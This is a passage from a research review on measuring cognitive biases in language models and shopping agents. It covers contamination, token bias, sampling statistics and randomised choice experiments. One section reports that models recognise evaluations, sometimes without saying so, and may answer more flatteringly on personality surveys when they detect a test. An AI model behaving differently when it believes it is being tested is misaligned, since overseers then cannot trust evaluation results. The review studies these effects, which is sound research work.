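Adapted tests can predict behaviour well. Ma and others, cited by Lin, adapted a human test of unconscious associations to measure whether models link 5,000 neutral words with positive or negative feelings. The scores correlated at more than 0.85 with the tone of text that the models wrote. This is an easier case than predicting investments from gambles, because the test and the behaviour both concern positive and negative language. But it suggests that researchers could keep the idea behind a human test and make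 the questions resemble the behaviour they want to predict.

Any such evidence applies only to the models tested. Lin warns that an update can change how a model responds to identical prompts, so anyone certifying an agent would have to repeat the test for each version. The result depends less on assumptions about traits when the test is closer to the job. A bank checking whether its lending agent is sensitive to framing would learn more from pairs of loan applications that differ only in wording than from the paired gambles.

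## Memorised questions, recognised tests and repeated sampling

A bias question with an undisputed right answer can still give a misleading score if it was in the model's training data. Many textbooks and web pages reprint the Linda problem, which dates from 1983, along with the correct answer, so a model can get it right by repeating text it was trained on. Researchers call the presence of test questions or their answers in training data "contamination".

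Changing the name in a question is not enough to rule out that a model recognises it. *What's the Problem, Linda?* (2023) describes an informal trial in which the researchers renamed Linda "Marta" and made her 33. ChatGPT avoided the usual mistake, and it gave an accurate textbook explanation of the Linda problem when asked about it. The researchers could not tell whether it had worked out the answer or recognised a familiar question.

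### New stories with the same logic

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) investigated this more systematically in *A Peek into Token Bias*. They generated new questions, changed words that should not affect the answers, and counted how many answers changed. They say a model has a "token bias" if such a change shifts its answers in a predictable direction.

Jiang and colleagues based 400 of the questions on short stories, news reports and medical cases, and had GPT-4 write the longer of the two options. In one example, Michelle is very hungry and finds nothing in her refrigerator. One option is that she will probably buy food at the grocery store, and the other adds that she will do so because she found nothing to eat at home. As in the Linda problem, the longer option cannot be more likely. They then replaced the plausible addition with an irrelevant one.

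GPT-4 Turbo answered 357 of the 400 questions correctly only when the addition was irrelevant and 7 only when it was plausible, so it got the plausible version wrong at least 89% of the time. In Bini and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-4 avoided the conjunction fallacy in every run. The new questions may be harder for reasons other than novelty, since "because she found nothing to eat" can sound like an explanation of the first option rather than an extra claim. Jiang and colleagues did not test people on the new questions, and people might also do badly. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to judge a model by one famous question.

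Without worked examples, GPT-4o did just as badly, with 360 questions that it answered correctly only when the addition was irrelevant. That number fell to 33 when the prompt included one worked example of a conjunction problem, and to 1 when it included three. So GPT-4o could apply the rule when the prompt pointed to it, but usually did not apply it to an ordinary-looking story without that help. A famous question may also point the model to the rule, because the model recognises the question.

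In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues used the Linda problem as the worked example, and in one condition they replaced Linda with a character called Bob. The same 500 questions followed in both conditions.

| Model | Right only after "Linda" | Right only after "Bob" | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 286 | 18 | −53.6 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 253 | 18 | −47.0 points |
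| GPT-3.5 | 164 | 18 | −29.2 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 110 | 13 | −19.4 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 73 | −16.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 | +0.8 points |

For GPT-4 Turbo, 123 questions had different outcomes in the two conditions, and 110 of them changed in the same direction. If the change of character made no difference, this would be about as likely as getting 110 heads in 123 coin tosses. GPT-4o showed no such effect when it answered directly, but it lost 8.4 points when the prompt also told it to think step by step.

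The models' training had probably linked the name Linda with correct reasoning about this kind of question, so the famous example helped them more than an unfamiliar one did. They were not recalling the answers, because the 500 questions were new.

The evidence is weaker for Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that celebrity names mislead models, since only 19 of their 54 comparisons on this point are statistically significant. For example, they say "Taylor Swift" misleads models because, unlike "Lauren", the name is associated with a record of success.

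Researchers can also keep the familiar story and change its logic. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites a test of whether GPT-4 understands that a character in a story can hold a false belief. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story put an object on a box instead of in it. An object on a box is in plain view, so the new wording probably changes what the character believes, but GPT-4 kept giving the answer to the familiar version.

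### When a model recognises a test

A model may also answer differently because it recognises that it is taking a test, even if it has never seen the questions before. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-statement questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. They varied the number of statements per prompt and started a new conversation for each batch. A model that saw only one statement had little evidence that it was taking a personality test.

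When given 20 statements per prompt instead of one, GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing, agreeable, conscientious and open, and as less neurotic. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. Across the five traits, the average change was 1.20 times the standard deviation of human scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, a change of that size would move an average person past about 38% of the population. Psychologists call the tendency to give answers that make a good impression "social desirability bias".

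Two further results link the change to recognition. After seeing any five of the statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When GPT-4 was told in the prompt that it was taking such a survey, a single statement produced about the same shift as five together.

When Salecha and colleagues reversed every statement, GPT-4's answers still moved in the flattering direction, though only by 0.54 standard deviations, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain all of the shift. Paraphrasing the statements made little difference, so the cause was not just memory of their exact wording. People tend to flatter themselves on questionnaires, and a program that has learned from their text may continue a questionnaire in the same way without trying to impress anyone.

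Ye and colleagues describe research in which models did not claim less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, but expressed them in answers to indirect prompts.

Some questionnaires for people include statements designed to catch flattering answers, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Few people could honestly agree with that statement, but it is unclear what a program's honest answer would be. *The Personality Trap* (2026) singles out these questionnaires as a particular concern if models recognise surveys. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests models for bias by asking whether such statements are true of them.

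The answer that makes the best impression on a test of cognitive bias is usually the rational one, so a model that recognises the test should look less biased. Some evidence supports this. In *Does Generative AI Exhibit Human-Like Cognitive Biases?*, Geva (2025) tested several models for 20 biases, chosen at random so that the researchers could not pick the ones most likely to produce a striking result. The size of a bias was related to whether the model recognised it. According to the Gillmore Centre's *Are AI Models as Irrationally Human as We Are?*, a report on a seminar Geva gave at Warwick Business School, models that recognise a bias test are less likely to imitate the human answer.

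Neither account gives the size of the effect, and the relationship does not show that recognition is the cause. More capable models may be better both at recognising a test and at working out the answer. Models also probably recognise the most famous biases most easily, and they are most likely to have memorised the textbook answers for those biases.

A better experiment would tell a model which bias a question tests and see whether its answer changes. Jiang and colleagues did something similar and found that hints, such as the name of the fallacy, improved accuracy. But when Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and warned them to avoid the mistakes, the models made human-like errors more often.

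### Evidence from 2026 models

System cards, the safety and performance reports that developers publish with new models, contain more recent evidence about whether models suspect that a whole conversation is an evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned the possibility of a test in about 6% of transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, which Anthropic calls a substantial increase. About nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported about 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the audits differed, so the two percentages do not show a decline.

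Counting such remarks misses any unstated suspicion. Anthropic therefore also compares the model's internal activity on prompts that describe a test with its activity on prompts that describe an ordinary conversation, then measures how strongly the difference appears in its activity on other transcripts. By both this measure and its own ratings of realism, Sonnet 5 could distinguish wholly invented scenarios from real use, but had more difficulty with scenarios based on real coding sessions.

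In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports significant rates of awareness of being tested, "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts the model's internal activity suggested it was considering whether it was in a test.

Rates of verbal test awareness do not always rise from one model to the next. Forkast, a news site, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found verbal signs of awareness in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo said the newer model might be less aware of the tests, or its awareness might be less visible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise advises readers to interpret an absence of failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

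These audits look for harmful behaviour, such as helping with fraud, and do not measure framing or anchoring. Their findings on how often models recognise tests, and how recognition changes behaviour, therefore do not apply directly to bias tests. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of recognition on Sonnet 5's behaviour. A textbook question about a bank teller is probably easier to identify as a test than a realistic coding session, but nobody has established how much of a 2026 model's bias score depends on recognising the test.

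### A thousand answers are not a thousand people

Asking a model the same question 1,000 times samples one model repeatedly, not a large group of subjects. How much the answers vary depends partly on the temperature setting. If an answer has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p<sup>1/T</sup>. Temperatures below 1 therefore exaggerate any preference the model has.

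Suppose a model answers the paired gambles with a single token. At temperature 1, it takes the sure option 60% of the time when the question describes gains and 40% when it describes losses.

| Temperature | Takes the sure option, gains | Takes the sure option, losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The model is the same in every row, yet the framing effect grows from 20 points to 100. Comparing models at different temperatures is therefore risky. Knipper and colleagues ran 24 of their 45 models only at a temperature of 0.2, but had to run another at 1.0, its lowest available setting.

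Sometimes a model gives the same answer in every run, which the Gillmore Centre lists among the "zero variance phenomena" that complicate this research. Low variation can make a trivial effect look large, because a common measure of effect size divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose an irrelevant detail raises a product's average rating by 0.1 on a five-point scale. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the effect size is 0.1, which is very small. If a model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.05, the same change gives an effect size of 2. Salecha and colleagues avoided this problem by using the standard deviation among people.

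Repeating a question also cannot show how much the result depends on wording or format. Lin reports that small changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, can change accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Oh and Demberg, whose work Lin describes, reversed many of the GPT models' apparent moral preferences by changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Asking the original questions a thousand times would have given a precise estimate for one set of labels without showing that the result depended on them.

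Suppose that a researcher instead writes ten paraphrases and collects 100 answers to each. Answers to the same paraphrase tend to be alike, so they provide less information than 1,000 independent answers would. The equivalent number of independent answers is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of answers and m is the number per paraphrase. The last term, ρ, is the correlation between answers to the same paraphrase, or the share of all variation that comes from differences between paraphrases. It would be about 0.5 if five paraphrases produced the biased answer 85% of the time and the other five produced it 15% of the time.

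To see where the formula comes from, let σ² be the total variance of the answers. Differences between paraphrases account for ρσ² of it, and random variation between runs for the remaining (1 − ρ)σ². The overall average smooths out the first part over only n/m paraphrases, but the second over all n answers. Its variance is therefore

ρσ²/(n/m) + (1 − ρ)σ²/n = σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/n

This is the variance that an average of n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent answers would have. With 100 answers to each of ten paraphrases and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000/(1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 20. If half the answers are biased, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for 1,000 independent answers.

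More runs barely help, but more paraphrases do. The table keeps ρ at 0.5.

| Design | Total answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 paraphrases, 100 answers each | 1,000 | 20 |
| 10 paraphrases, 1,000 answers each | 10,000 | 20 |
| 100 paraphrases, 10 answers each | 1,000 | 182 |
| 1,000 paraphrases, 1 answer each | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The same calculation applies when prompts are grouped by scenario. At each temperature, Knipper and colleagues gave a model 2,500 prompts about risky choice, all variations on 20 scenarios. If ρ within a scenario were 0.5, the 2,500 answers would provide as much information as about 40 independent ones. Lin recommends reporting the correlation and the number of groups, and warns that some standard statistical corrections are unreliable when there are few groups.

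More paraphrases give a better estimate for a single model, but only testing more models shows whether others behave the same way. Even then, models from the same family share much of their training, so 45 models provide less information than 45 independent subjects would.

### Designing better questions

Researchers can try to avoid contamination by using new questions. Jiang and colleagues' method, which fills templates from lists of people, jobs and events, can produce any number of them. But a new story can still be recognisable as a version of an old problem. New questions also have no human results to compare with, so researchers must test people again. Once published, the questions may end up in the next model's training data.

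*Meaningless is better* (2024) describes a more drastic method that replaces the words that trigger a bias with meaningless strings. This improves models' answers and can help identify which words cause an error. But a question without those words no longer measures how a model responds to ordinary language.

Parallel forms are different versions of a test that should give the same score. Comparing them shows whether a result depends on the wording, but all the versions may share a flaw. The models in Salecha and colleagues' study answered related statements consistently, with a reliability above 0.8 on each trait, where 0.7 is usually considered adequate. Yet GPT-4's scores shifted by more than a standard deviation depending on how many statements were in the prompt. Lin points out that flattering answers can inflate reliability, because a model that endorses every desirable statement appears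 consistent.

Shuffling the options stops a position effect from favouring one answer on average, but the model can still choose by position. The results for each order therefore matter as well as the average.

Letting a model answer in its own words avoids option labels, but the reply then has to be interpreted. Knipper and colleagues used a program that looked for phrases resembling each option and for positive or negative words nearby. Such a program might misread a reply that praises one surgeon's record before recommending the other surgeon.

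Sampling over many prompts gives a more realistic margin of error, but only for prompts like those the researcher wrote. Results from a thousand short multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in a long conversation with a customer, and the model may recognise all of the questions as tests.

Using realistic material addresses test recognition more directly, and Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its safety audits after testing Sonnet 4.5. A researcher testing for bias could base the pairs of loan applications suggested earlier on real ones. Real cases seldom have a single right answer, so the researcher would have to look for bias by comparing the model's decisions on the two versions.

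## Measuring bias by randomised choices: shopping agents

A pair of loan applications that differ only in wording can reveal one bias at a time. A randomised choice experiment randomly varies many features of the options at once, then uses statistics to estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Researchers have used this method on AI agents that shop for people. The shopping tasks don't need right answers, because an agent shows a bias whenever its choice changes with a feature that should make no difference, such as a product's place on the page.

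### The mock shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES. An agent searches for a type of product and receives a screenshot of eight listings in two rows of four. The researchers prompt it to use its own judgement to choose a good product for someone with no particular requirements. The agent explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart.

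The products came from Amazon and covered eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. Allouah and colleagues generated 500 scenarios for each category. In every scenario they changed the listings at random:

- They shuffled the eight products among the eight places.
- They multiplied each price by a random factor, usually between about 0.55 and 1.8.
- They moved each rating up or down by as much as 80% of its distance from the maximum of 5, so a product rated 4.5 could get any rating from 4.1 to 4.9.
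- They multiplied each number of reviews by a random factor.
- They put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four products, an "Overall Pick" tag on one of the others, and a tag such as "Only 3 Remaining" on one more.

Shuffling matters because real shops tend to list popular products first. An agent that chose products only for their quality would often pick the first one, and an observer could mistake this for a preference for the top of the page. In ACES, the best product is equally likely to be in any of the eight positions.

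The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in August 2025. Each model made nearly 4,000 choices. Allouah and colleagues left out reasoning models, which they considered too slow for this kind of work.

### From choices to odds

The analysis assumes that the agent gives each product a score, called its utility, and buys the product with the highest score. The utility of product j in scenario i is

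U<sub>ij</sub> = β<sub>pos</sub>·x<sub>ij</sub> + β<sub>tag</sub>·tag<sub>ij</sub> + β<sub>price</sub> ln(price<sub>ij</sub>) + β<sub>rating</sub> rating<sub>ij</sub> + β<sub>reviews</sub> ln(reviews<sub>ij</sub>) + θ<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>

Here x<sub>ij</sub> is the product's row and column, and tag<sub>ij</sub> is the set of tags it has. Each coefficient β measures how strongly a feature affects the choice. θ<sub>j</sub> covers the product's fixed features, such as its brand and picture. The last term, ε<sub>ij</sub>, is random. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) describe this approach as splitting utility into a systematic part and an unobservable part.

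Let V<sub>ij</sub> be the systematic part, meaning everything except ε<sub>ij</sub>. If the random terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability that the agent chooses product j is

P<sub>ij</sub> = e<sup>V<sub>ij</sub></sup> / (e<sup>V<sub>i1</sub></sup> + e<sup>V<sub>i2</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>V<sub>i8</sub></sup>)

This is the conditional logit model, which *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) traces to work by Luce in 1959 and McFadden in 1974. A computer searches for the coefficients that make the agent's actual choices most probable.

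The coefficients are easier to understand as odds. If two products differ only in their row, dividing the top one's probability of being chosen by the other's cancels everything except e<sup>β</sup>, where β is the top-row coefficient. For Claude Sonnet 4, β was 1.224, so the agent was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, β was 1.045 and 0.344, which gives odds of about 2.8 and 1.4.

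GPT-4.1 also had a coefficient of 1.122 for the first column compared with the fourth. Adding the row and column coefficients multiplies their effects on the odds, so the model's odds of choosing the top-left product over an identical one at the bottom right were e<sup>1.045 + 1.122</sup>, or about 8.7.

### Position, tags and price

If all eight products were identical, an agent with no position effect would choose each place 12.5% of the time. The coefficients imply these rates instead:

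| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

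All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. The preference for the top row might be justified if position is evidence of quality, as it could be when shops put popular products first. That reasoning can't justify all three column preferences, since they contradict one another.

It is harder to judge whether the effects of tags are biases. If a product's chance of selection was 10% without a tag, "Overall Pick" raised it to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Sponsored" lowered it to 8.9%, 8.0% and 7.9%, respectively. The scarcity tag had a clear effect only on Gemini, where it lowered the chance of selection. The tags in ACES carried no information because the experimenters had assigned them at random, but the agents could not know that. In a real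 shop, following the platform's recommendation may be reasonable.

Allouah and colleagues also expressed each effect as a price. If a product moves to the top row, its seller can multiply the price by some factor λ before the product's utility falls back to where it was. That factor satisfies

β<sub>price</sub> ln λ + β<sub>row</sub> = 0, so λ = e<sup>−β<sub>row</sub>/β<sub>price</sub></sup>

The price coefficient for Claude Sonnet 4 was −1.623, so λ is e<sup>1.224/1.623</sup>, or 2.13. The table shows the price rise that would cancel each of four advantages.

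| Model | Top row instead of bottom | "Overall Pick" tag | Rating 0.1 higher | Twice as many reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 112.6% | 92.2% | 35.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.2% | 64.5% | 67.3% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.0% | 137.8% | 27.9% | 17.2% |

The largest of these figures are extrapolations, because few of the random price changes were as large as a doubling. The formula also assumes a smooth trade-off among all features, but an agent might instead pick out the best-rated products and then take the cheapest. In that case, a rating rise of 0.1 would be decisive in some scenarios and irrelevant in others, and the coefficient would describe only the average. All the estimates come from 64 products, so the effects could differ for other goods.

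Sellers can also influence the agents. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's title in each category, using only true features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, although three-quarters of the individual changes were not statistically significant. The increase may be justified if the new titles were better, but the agents may also have favoured them because a model wrote them, a preference that *AI–AI bias* documents.

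### Choices with one right answer

Another ACES experiment left little doubt about what counts as an error. The eight products were identical, except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. Choosing any other listing violated the norm of dominance, since none of the others was better in any way. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong listing. Random choice would be wrong 87.5% of the time.

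| Model | 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

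Newer models usually did better, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated listing four times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7. It also did worse when every price was different, failing to choose the cheapest listing 8.3% of the time when prices typically varied by about 30 cents.

The agents' explanations suggest several causes. Sometimes the agent described all the listings as identical, so it had probably misread the screenshot. Calling this failure of perception a bias would be misleading. In other cases the agent noticed the better listing but dismissed it, for example because it thought the lower price might be a display error or because it preferred the "standard" price. Sometimes it identified the better listing and chose another without giving a reason.

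### Changing the instructions, the page or the model

The default prompt in ACES leaves nearly everything to the agent, so the position effects might appear only because the agent has little else to base its choice on. In September 2025, Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other prompts. One told the agent not to be influenced by position, and the other added that the user was price sensitive. The table gives the odds of choosing a top-row product over an identical one below it.

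| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Ignore position | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Ignore position, and the user is price sensitive | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Telling the models to ignore position did not remove the position effect from any of them. Allouah and colleagues report a significant reduction only for Gemini, but their figures suggest a small reduction for Claude too. Claude's top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039, a drop of more than three times the standard error of the difference.

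Mentioning the user's budget reduced the effect of position by more than the odds suggest, because it also made the agents much more sensitive to price. With the default prompt, a place in the top row offset a price rise of 105% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 97% for GPT-4.1. With the price-sensitive prompt, it offset only 11% and 7%. The "Overall Pick" tag also lost almost all its influence on these two models. Position effects are therefore a much smaller risk to a customer who states a clear preference than the headline odds imply, though overpaying by 11% is still expensive.

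The position effects persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of screenshots, so misreading images doesn't explain them. The odds of choosing the first product over an identical one in eighth place were about 7.5 to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.9 to 1 for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third product most, with odds of 2.0 to 1. GPT-4.1 no longer favoured the first product when told in the prompt that the user was price sensitive.

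Updating a model can change its preferences even when the shop stays the same. While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The top-row coefficient rose from −0.071, a very slight preference for the bottom row, to 0.586, or odds of 1.8 in favour of the top. One washing machine's share of sales fell by 25.6 percentage points, and a different product became the most popular office lamp.

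A model can change while its name stays the same, so an estimate of its bias needs a date as well as a model name. Between August and September 2025, the top-row coefficient of the released Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.344 to 0.659, while those of the other two models barely changed.

### Do people respond as strongly?

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested people as well as models, which Allouah and colleagues did not. Their system, ABxLab, alters web pages before an agent sees them. Each of 17 models compared two products from the same category, shown in separate browser tabs, and put one in the cart. The experimenters varied which product came first and added a "nudge" to one of them, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter. Thirty people each made 50 choices between the same pairs.

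The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of selection.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

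Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are "strongly biased choosers". This is clearly true of GPT-4.1 Nano, which took the first product almost regardless of what it was. For most of the other agents, rating and price had the largest effects, and an agent that knows nothing about its user has good reason to buy the better-rated or cheaper product. Some of the nudges also contained real information, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" or a warning that the product could not be returned.

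The human figures are low partly because people have tastes of their own. A small difference in ratings won't sway people who already prefer the look of one lamp or the other. The sample of people was also small, and only nudges had a statistically significant effect on them. Most of the models ran at a temperature of 0.1, which turns a slight preference into a nearly certain choice. The table is good evidence that agents follow visible cues more uniformly than people do, but weaker evidence that they choose worse.

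Nudges had a larger effect when Cherep and colleagues made the products' ratings and prices equal, which left a line of text as one of the few differences between them. A nudge then raised a product's chance of being chosen by 53.3 percentage points with GPT-5 and 55.9 with Claude Sonnet 4. A further experiment with six models added the user's priorities to the prompt. Nudges had almost no effect when the prompt said that the user did not trust expert recommendations, but agents followed them almost every time when it said that the user valued such recommendations.

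A later experiment from the same group has a clearer norm because each choice earns points. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), the player sees several baskets of prizes whose values are hidden. The player can spend points to reveal values one at a time, then picks a basket and keeps its value minus the points spent. Fourteen models played a version of this game that people had played in earlier research.

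People chose a particular basket 51% of the time when it had no special status and 88% of the time when the game offered it as the default. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and two other models accepted the default every time. The default was usually a good basket, so accepting it tended to earn a good score. With a default, people's average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models earned 175 to 179.

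Random suggestions are a better test of gullibility. When the game suggested a basket at the start, people took it 35% of the time, and eight of the models took it significantly more often. Most models also earned less than people in these trials. But some of them had earned less than people even without a suggestion, so gullibility accounts for only part of the gap.

The strongest reasoning models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people in how often they followed defaults or suggestions. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults and 64% of early suggestions. More reasoning reduced both rates, but medium effort cost about 100 times as much as minimal effort in the trials with defaults. ACES excluded reasoning, so its results may overstate the biases of an agent that reasons for longer, though a company that wants cheap and fast agents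 may well switch reasoning off.

### Position effects in other shops

ABxLab also tested the three main ACES models, and their position preferences did not carry over. In ACES, all three favoured the top row, and in the text lists Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product. In ABxLab, when ratings and prices were equal, all three favoured the product they saw second. The advantage was 13.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1, 23.5 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 50.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Gemini chose the second product about three times in four.

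One likely reason is that an ACES agent sees all the products at once, while an ABxLab agent opens the pages one at a time and has read the second more recently. Models can favour material at either end of a prompt, so changing the layout could easily reverse the preference.

Microsoft's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), produced another pattern. In it, one agent acts for a customer who wants, say, a particular Mexican dish and outdoor seating. The agent searches a list of restaurants and messages some of them. Other agents answer for the restaurants and make offers.

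When three identical businesses appeared in the search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, wherever it was listed. The order in which offers arrived had a much larger effect. Across all the models, the first offer won 60% to 100% of the time and the third rarely won. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first made a business 10 to 30 times more likely to be chosen. The gap was smaller in their most even result, where GPT-4.1 was hiring a contractor and chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of about 4.5.

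Accepting the first offer is a mistake only when a later offer would have been better by enough to justify the wait. Bansal and colleagues have some indirect evidence that agents make this mistake. When they increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers. But the longer list may also have worsened their choices in other ways, and the experiment did not separate these explanations.

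More recent work also finds that agents favour the first option, but less strongly. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when there was little else to guide the choice. Being listed first offset a price difference of at most 3.2% for models whose choices depended on price, but more than 80% for Amazon's Nova Micro and a small Llama model, whose choices depended little on price. When the agents saw pictures, position decided almost every choice, so the experimenters could not measure the effect of anything else.

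That is a practical reason to balance the order of options even in a study of something else. Balancing may not be enough if the products are also numbered, as they often are in screenshots prepared for agents. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) points out that the numbers usually follow the products' positions on the shelf, so a bias towards low numbers looks the same as a bias towards the top left. A study has to vary number and position separately to distinguish the two biases.

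### When an agent knows its customer

The same method works if the experimenter varies the customer instead of the shop. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents access to the profiles and emails of 32 invented users. The users covered every combination of five traits with two values each, such as being rich or in financial trouble. Every user made the same kinds of request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes.

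Eight of the 13 agents systematically recommended more expensive options to richer users. The table shows the difference between the average prices of the options recommended to rich and poor users for some of the models, most of which are newer than those in the other experiments.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
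| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

The small gaps at the bottom have different causes. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials. GPT-5-nano found the information, but it had little effect on the model's advice.

Whether the larger gaps are errors depends on the request. A rich traveller may well prefer a more comfortable seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the more expensive recommendations would make users worse off. A request for the cheapest flight removes that doubt. Given this request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that averaged $336 for rich users and $128 for poor ones. Each average covers five recommendations, so even a perfect set would average more than the cheapest fare, but the average would be the same for both groups. The gap was much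 smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($20).

Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that agents may take "cheapest" to depend on what the user can afford. In line with this, setting a price limit in dollars brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hiding the user's financial details also removed most of the gap, but hiding other details did not, and hiding the user's job widened GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%. All the users and offers were made up, and each user was either clearly rich or clearly poor, so the differences among real customers could be smaller.

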